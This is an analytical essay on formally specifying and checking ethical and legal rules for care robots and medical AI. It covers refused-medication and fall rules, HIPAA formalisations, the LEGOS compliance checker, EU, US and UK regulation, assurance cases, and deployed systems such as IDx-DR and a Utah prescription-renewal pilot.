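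ALMI's fall rule exists because a person who has fallen may not want anyone called. A general instruction to consult a human in doubtful cases would override that person's refusal while appearing to avoid the question of whether to respect it.

The best reply is to treat the handover as a rule that needs the same care as the others. Stakeholders can decide whom the robot calls, how long it waits, and what it does until somebody answers. They can favour reversible actions, such as delaying a vitamin, over irreversible ones, such as giving an injection. This test is less helpful with critical medicine, where waiting may cause irreversible harm.

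### Deciding not to deploy

Calinescu and colleagues treat some conflicts as a reason not to use the system at all. They would cancel a project if any stage of their process fails and returning to earlier stages does not help. This could happen, for example, if stakeholders disagree about the requirements, if capabilities are too difficult or expensive to build, or if the system is no longer useful without its objectionable capabilities. They consider such a cancellation a positive outcome because it prevents a harmful deployment and may show where regulation or technology needs more work.

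The other methods also work better when cancelling the robot is a real option, because agreement is then better evidence that stakeholders accept the result. Stakeholders who know that the robot will be deployed whatever they say have little bargaining power, and a facilitator under pressure to finish may record a compromise that nobody accepts.

However, the patient may still be harmed if the robot is not deployed. Someone who lives alone and forgets her insulin may have no nurse to take the robot's place. Cancelling because of disagreement also gives a veto to anyone who refuses to compromise, and Calinescu and colleagues do not specify how much disagreement justifies cancelling. They list better negotiation methods, with formal criteria for when to stop, among the open problems.

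Their process allows developers to return to the first stage and remove a capability that causes ethical problems, so they often don't have to abandon the whole robot. If a robot can remind a user about insulin, hand her the pen and report a refusal, but cannot inject her, it cannot carry out home B's rule. Stakeholders would still have to decide when it reports a refusal and to whom, but they would no longer have to agree on when a machine may inject someone against her will. Adding capabilities can also help. In another scenario, Jones and colleagues describe a ship that cannot both inspect a drifting object and stop a pirate attack, so it sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon and deals with the pirates first.

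### Do principles settle anything in practice?

Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Medicine also relies on general principles, but it has shared aims, a duty to the patient, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and professional and legal accountability. He argued that AI development largely lacks these supports, so agreement on principles may conceal disagreement about what follows from them.

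The refused insulin supports his point about principles. Homes A and B could display the same poster about autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Townsend and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that abstract principles do not include instructions for applying them. In their view, principles identify what counts for or against an action, and their procedure is meant to supply the steps between principle and practice.

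Their reply answers only part of the objection. A procedure for writing rules is a method, but it does not give the engineer who sets a time limit a duty to the patient, or make anyone accountable for the result. Clinicians who help write the rules have professional duties, but these do not bind the manufacturer.

### Can a finite set of rules ever be complete?

In 1950 Alan Turing denied that anyone could write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. Both Calinescu and colleagues and Townsend and colleagues quote this remark. Furlan defends a related claim in moral philosophy, the uncodifiability thesis, and describes it as the view that nobody can list all the exceptions to moral principles in a finite or reasonable way.

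The objection needs careful wording when it concerns a machine, because a machine's rule set can be complete in one sense. Leaving timing aside, a robot with 20 true-or-false measures can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of readings, and a few rules with broad conditions can assign a response to every one of them. But the readings do not capture every relevant difference between users. A user who refuses insulin because she has skipped lunch and one who refuses because she is confused may produce identical readings, so the robot has to treat them alike. Adding a measure for meals separates these two users, but another pair will still produce identical readings.

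Some philosophers still think that a moral principle can be complete. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whom Townsend and colleagues discuss in a footnote to their 2022 paper, hold that a principle can refer to all the relevant defeaters at once without naming each of them. Such a principle might say that one should respect a refusal unless some other consideration defeats it. A thoughtful nurse could apply this principle, but a robot could not, because it has no way to detect a consideration that the principle leaves unspecified. If rule writers instead listed every exception, the rule would be too long for anyone to learn or use, and Townsend and colleagues quote Horty's doubt that anyone could even formulate it. They therefore treat the list of defeaters as permanently open.

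Jones and colleagues conclude that neither training nor rule design can eliminate every conflict in advance, and that machines will need to construct and justify new courses of action in unfamiliar situations. They found no existing system with all the kinds of knowledge this would require. One of their simulations shows a risk of this flexibility. A ship with an urgent order to return to port discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard and weighs the value of a rescue against the danger of running out of fuel. In some runs, the ship turned back after spotting the sailor. This violates a widely held norm that the calculation had left out: rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. When the researchers added a fixed rule that the ship must always rescue a sailor it had spotted, it performed almost as well overall.

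The same point applies to a care robot without explicit rules. When a user refuses her insulin, whatever the robot does will reflect a choice between preventing harm and respecting her autonomy. That choice may lie in its training data, in the penalty an engineer assigned to missed doses, or in the order of two lines of code, and the people who made it may not have noticed. Defenders of SLEEC rules can reply to both objections that written rules make such choices visible, even when the rules are incomplete or disputed. Townsend and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people can identify conflicts they cannot fully resolve, and that they may have to live with some deep ones.

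This reply is persuasive but incomplete. Anyone who reads the medication rules can see that they give a user one minute instead of the two hours in the plain-English version, and can object. The same is true of the repaired ALMI rule, which protects a fallen user's refusal for only one minute. But somebody has to read the rules with the patient's interests in mind, and a single changed number is easy to overlook.

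The name of a measure can also hide part of the choice. In the medication rules, medicationIsCritical is either true or false, and whoever sets it for each drug determines whether the robot may override a refusal. A blood-pressure tablet could reasonably be classified either way, since missing one dose rarely matters but missing a month of doses may. The rules do not record who made that classification or why. Stakeholders reviewing the choice would need to see the list of drugs as well as the rules.

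## Law, regulators and medical systems in use

Health law, like the rules about refused medicine, depends on judgements, such as what counts as a "reasonable" effort or a "necessary" disclosure. Researchers were translating parts of health law into checkable rules before SLEEC rules existed, and they had to decide how to handle such words.

### A privacy law as a program

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits when hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities" may disclose information about patients. Vanderbilt hospital wanted an easily maintained system for checking its messages and worked on the problem with Stanford researchers (Ho and Sundaram, 2008, *A prolog based HIPAA online compliance auditor*).

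In *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009) translated part of HIPAA into Prolog, a logic programming language, and tried the program in a prototype messaging portal for a hospital. According to Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program*, they translated one statement at a time and published the code beside the legal text so that others could check it.

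DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, covered more of the law. They encoded its clauses on transmitting information as 58 permissions, 7 restrictions and 19 exceptions. One permission allows a hospital to send records to another provider for treatment, and one restriction requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes. Leaving aside patients' requests to see their own records, a disclosure is lawful if:

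(at least one permission applies) and (every restriction is satisfied)

This structure produces few rule conflicts. If one clause permits a disclosure and another forbids it, the hospital can obey both by not disclosing. Two clauses conflict only if one requires a disclosure that the other forbids. One such requirement is the duty to answer a patient's request for her records, typically within 30 days.

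A system can comply with HIPAA and still create a value conflict. DeYoung and colleagues note that HIPAA allows disclosures for treatment without the patient's consent. A hospital's robot could therefore send a patient's readings to a clinic over her objection. If stakeholders added a rule forbidding this, a checker would find no conflict between that rule and HIPAA, because HIPAA permits the disclosure but does not require it.

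### "Reasonable efforts" and "minimum necessary"

Under section 164.502(b)(1) of the HIPAA rules, a covered entity must make "reasonable efforts" to limit the information it discloses to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. The full formalisation, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, turns this into a restriction on every message:

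If p1 is acting as a covered entity and t is protected health information, then believes-minimum-necessary-for-purpose(p1, p2, (q, t), u).

Here p1 is the sender, p2 the recipient, q the patient, t the type of information and u the purpose. The table compares the formula with the words of the law.

| Words in the law | In the formula | Who or what supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "covered entity" | The sender's current role | A record of roles |
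| "protected health information" | The type of information | A person, or a standard data format |
| "intended purpose" | A label on the message | The sender, or a later auditor |
| "minimum necessary" | A statement about the sender's belief | An "oracle" outside the logic |
| "reasonable efforts" | Nothing | Nobody |

An oracle is a source of yes-or-no answers that the logic takes as given. In practice it would be a person. The formula specifies when that person must make a judgement, but not how to make it.

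Leaving out "efforts" makes the formula looser than the law in some cases and stricter in others. A clerk who sends a patient's entire history without checking what is needed satisfies the formula if he believes that all of it was necessary. A hospital that trains its staff and checks its messages may still violate the formula by sending one unnecessary page, although it might have a good defence under the law.

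The Prolog version also relies on a belief, but it applies the requirement only when the recipient is another covered entity. The legal text has no such limit on disclosures. In the code as DeYoung and colleagues reproduce it, the rule for the whole section also joins this requirement to the permissions with semicolons, which mean "or" in Prolog. A comment marks the requirement "must satisfy", but Prolog ignores comments. Unless another part of the program corrects this, a message that meets the minimum-necessary requirement would count as permitted even if no other clause allowed it.

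The requirement does not apply when a provider receives the information for treatment, so a hospital's robot could send a full record to an ambulance crew. That exception would not cover the same message to the patient's daughter. To follow the rule, the robot has to identify the recipient and the purpose of the message.

### How much of the law a computer can enforce

DeYoung and colleagues estimate that a computer could enforce 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses without anyone auditing individual disclosures. Another 30 would need only a little work from a trained non-expert. The remaining 37, or 44%, would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. One such clause lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime.

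Good design can settle some questions in advance. If a hospital's information desk has access only to directory information and answers only directory requests, nobody has to check the purpose of each reply. For questions that design leaves open, DeYoung and colleagues suggest that software should treat the conditions as met, allow the disclosure, and leave people to audit the logs afterwards. Waiting for approval could delay emergency care. Auditing afterwards is reasonable when a doctor opens a record in an emergency, but riskier when a machine repeats the same mistake with every patient until the first audit.

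Some provisions could not become rules about messages. For example, a covered entity is out of compliance if it knew that a recipient of its data had a pattern of serious breaches. This is a failure of oversight, so there is no particular message to allow or block.

DeYoung and colleagues also found problems in the laws by reading them closely enough to write the formulas, before any solver ran. HIPAA allows disclosures to a public health authority for controlling disease, but they could not tell whether the authority may later use the data for another lawful purpose. They also found what they consider a loophole in GLBA, a US law on financial privacy. A company that receives customer data from a bank faces limits on passing the data on, but the next company to receive it does not.

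*Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies* (2022) describes a later system that treats a policy as a set of limits on possible stories, in which people with different roles take actions. Users can ask whether an outcome is possible, or which HIPAA clauses a sequence of events would break. For example, a patient could check whether their employer could learn their diagnosis, without reading the law.

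### Checking a design against the law

*Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) presents LEGOS, a tool that checks a system's requirements against the law before the system is built. LEGOS works like the insufficiency check for SLEEC rules, except that the harm it checks for is a breach of the law.

Their main example comes from Ontario's health privacy law, which they summarise as a ban on accessing information that is inaccurate or out of date. An imaginary data centre has three requirements:

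- It may read a data item only if it first collected that item at least 15 days ago.
- It may update an item only if more than a week has passed since it last collected or updated it.
- It may read a value only if it collected or updated that value within the past week.

LEGOS finds a breach because the centre can collect the same item again. Suppose the item is a patient's allergies, which the centre first records on day 0. It collects "none" on day 13 and "penicillin" on day 14. On day 16 it may still read "none", since it collected that value three days earlier. Feng and colleagues add a fourth requirement that bans collecting an item twice, and LEGOS then proves the breach impossible. A value now stays readable for a week and cannot change in that time, so the centre always reads the latest one.

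The repaired requirements would be dangerous in a hospital, although the paper does not discuss this. Suppose the centre updates the record to "none" on day 15, and the patient reacts to penicillin on day 17. The requirements forbid the centre from correcting the record until after day 22 but allow it to keep reading "none". The legal property still holds, because the formula counts the last stored value as accurate without comparing it with the patient's actual condition.

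The formula also leaves out the law's open-ended terms. According to the Government of Ontario, custodians of health information must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their records are accurate. How accurate the records must be also depends on what the purpose requires. An emergency doctor may prefer an old medication list to none if she knows its age, but the formula would deny her access to a superseded one.

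Feng and colleagues also tested LEGOS on larger systems, including one for monitoring COVID patients at home, with 45 requirements and seven legal properties. With no limit on the search, LEGOS proved two of the properties and found violations of the other five, involving 8 to 16 data actions. The written requirements allow these violations, whether or not the working system ever committed them.

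The search can miss violations that take more actions than its limit allows. For two of the properties, the shortest violation takes 16 actions, so a search limited to 10 found nothing. LEGOS labels such a result "bounded", but the label could easily be lost when someone copies the result into a compliance report. The method also handles only safety properties, whose violation is complete after a finite number of events. It cannot test a duty to inform a patient "eventually", because however long she has waited, the system might still inform her later.

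### What regulators ask for

Calinescu and colleagues use the law as a starting point in their process for writing SLEEC rules. They intend the ALMI robot for use in the EU, so its rules have to reflect the EU's AI Act and data protection law. In the UK, developers would also draw on health, consumer and data protection law and on guidance from bodies such as the Care Quality Commission. Calinescu and colleagues expect the process to reveal gaps in these laws and guidance too.

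Under EU law, whether a robot that helps with cooking is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Monitoring a patient's vital signs for medical reasons would usually qualify. The Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm it could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. In these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence, including its clinical evaluation.

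Under the AI Act, manufacturers of medical devices that use AI and need this independent assessment will also have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives two postponed dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses that have the earlier date, so the developers of a system like DAISY would need legal advice on which date applies.

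In the US, some software that advises clinicians falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. A system that diagnoses or treats patients without that review is subject to the rules, and its manufacturer needs evidence that it is safe and effective or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA can also approve a plan for specified future changes, so a manufacturer that expects to revise its system's ethical or legal rules would benefit from including those revisions in the plan.

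In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require evidence of safety and performance. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report incidents. An NHS standard for England, DCB0129, requires manufacturers of health software to produce a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use.

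None of these regimes requires a formal check of ethical rules or accepts a result showing no conflicts as a substitute for clinical evidence. A manufacturer could still include that result in its risk-management or design file.

Such a file may matter a great deal for EU products. In *Ponderarium, a place for Cyber Physical System conformity assessment*, Nguyen, Sacré and colleagues (2026) argue that EU rules require an assessment of the documentation but not of the product itself, and that authorities may examine a product's actual conformity only after an accident. This is the researchers' interpretation, not an official position, and the documentation for a medical device normally includes test results. But if they are broadly right, a conflict report could impress an assessor who never sees the robot make mistakes, such as mishearing a patient.

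Ponderarium searches a product's source code for "signals" related to a legal requirement, such as a line that reads temperatures in Celsius. Its developers tried it on open-source software for a medical device. An assessor must interpret each signal. For example, finding `humanAssents` in a care robot's code would show that the program mentions assent, but not that the robot stops when the user says no.

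### A conflict report in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In 2023, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues proposed one for ethical questions in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The case's main claim is that using the system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. To support it, developers argue that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. They must also disclose enough about the system for others to examine the argument.

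The table applies these claims to the ALMI robot.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a conflict report could add |
|---|---|---|
| Users benefit | Trials with people who need help at home | The rules do not prevent the robot from doing its listed tasks |
| The remaining risks are tolerable | Measured error rates, hazard analysis and trials | Obeying the rules prevents the harms that stakeholders listed |
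| Users keep enough control | Studies that include users who refuse help | The duty to respect a refusal does not clash with other rules |
| Benefits and risks fall fairly | Results for different groups of users and carers | Nothing |
| Others can examine the system | Logs, design records and explanations | The rules, the conflicts found and the reasons for each repair |

The report can support only a narrow claim, such as "Under N-Check's reading of 'unless', this version of the rules has no vacuous conflicts and allows none of the listed harms." Reviewers would also need the list of harms, any assumptions about how events and measures are related, and the names of anyone who dismissed a reported fault as spurious. If anyone changes a time limit, the developers have to run the check again before relying on the claim.

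The case should also cover unresolved conflicts. One conflict seems to remain under ALMI's revised fall rule, and the developers could respond by arguing that the robot always calls promptly after a smoke alarm. They would have to support that argument with a conformance check and timing tests, because it depends on the robot's software.

Finding a conflict is stronger evidence than finding none, because a genuine conflict disproves the claim that the robot can always obey its rules, while the absence of one removes only one reason to doubt that the robot is acceptable. A clinician reviewing the case should therefore ask to see the failed checks and what people did about them. Calinescu and colleagues propose cancelling a project over such failures, but the law does not require this.

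### Retinal screening and prescription renewals

No medical system in clinical use is known to have had its ethical rules formally checked. ALMI is a prototype, and the autonomous systems now used with patients were introduced in other ways.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise the advice is to repeat the screening in 12 months.

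The FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. At the first rate, it would miss about 126 of every 1,000 patients with more than mild disease and tell them to come back in a year. A conflict check would not find these errors because they come from misreading the image, and the rule "refer if positive, otherwise rescreen in 12 months" is consistent.

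Checking the rules around the device could be more useful. The FDA advised against using it for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, blurred vision and floaters. These restrictions work like defeaters. If a clinic's written procedure left them out, and someone had listed "a patient with blurred vision waits 12 months" as a harm, the insufficiency check would report the gap.

Incident records are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. The FDA's public database, MAUDE, depends on reports from manufacturers, hospitals, patients and others. Someone who loses sight a year after a false negative may never connect the loss with the screening, and someone who does file a report might blame the software for a mistake in the clinic's procedure.

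In a Utah pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for common medicines for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Under the announced terms, doctors first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This tests the system on real requests, which checking its rules cannot do. But even if the doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

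Rare combinations of circumstances are harder still to find by review. Imagine that a renewal system had these two rules, which do not come from Utah's pilot:

- When a stable patient requests her blood-pressure medicine, renew it within 1 day.
- When a patient requests this medicine and her last kidney test is more than a year old, do not renew it for 7 days.

The rules conflict when a stable patient has an old test result. If this applied to 1 request in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one such case in 250 reviews would be about 22% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). A conflict checker would find the conflict however rare the case was. Someone would then have to decide whether the patient should go a week without the medicine or take it without an up-to-date test. A short emergency supply might be better than either.

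The doctors are better at catching problems that nobody has written down. One might notice that a patient has requested a refill far too early, or that her message mentions dizziness. The checker also needs explicit rules, so if a language model decides on renewals from general instructions and examples, the developers would first have to write out when it must renew a prescription, refuse it or call a doctor, and then show that the model follows those rules.
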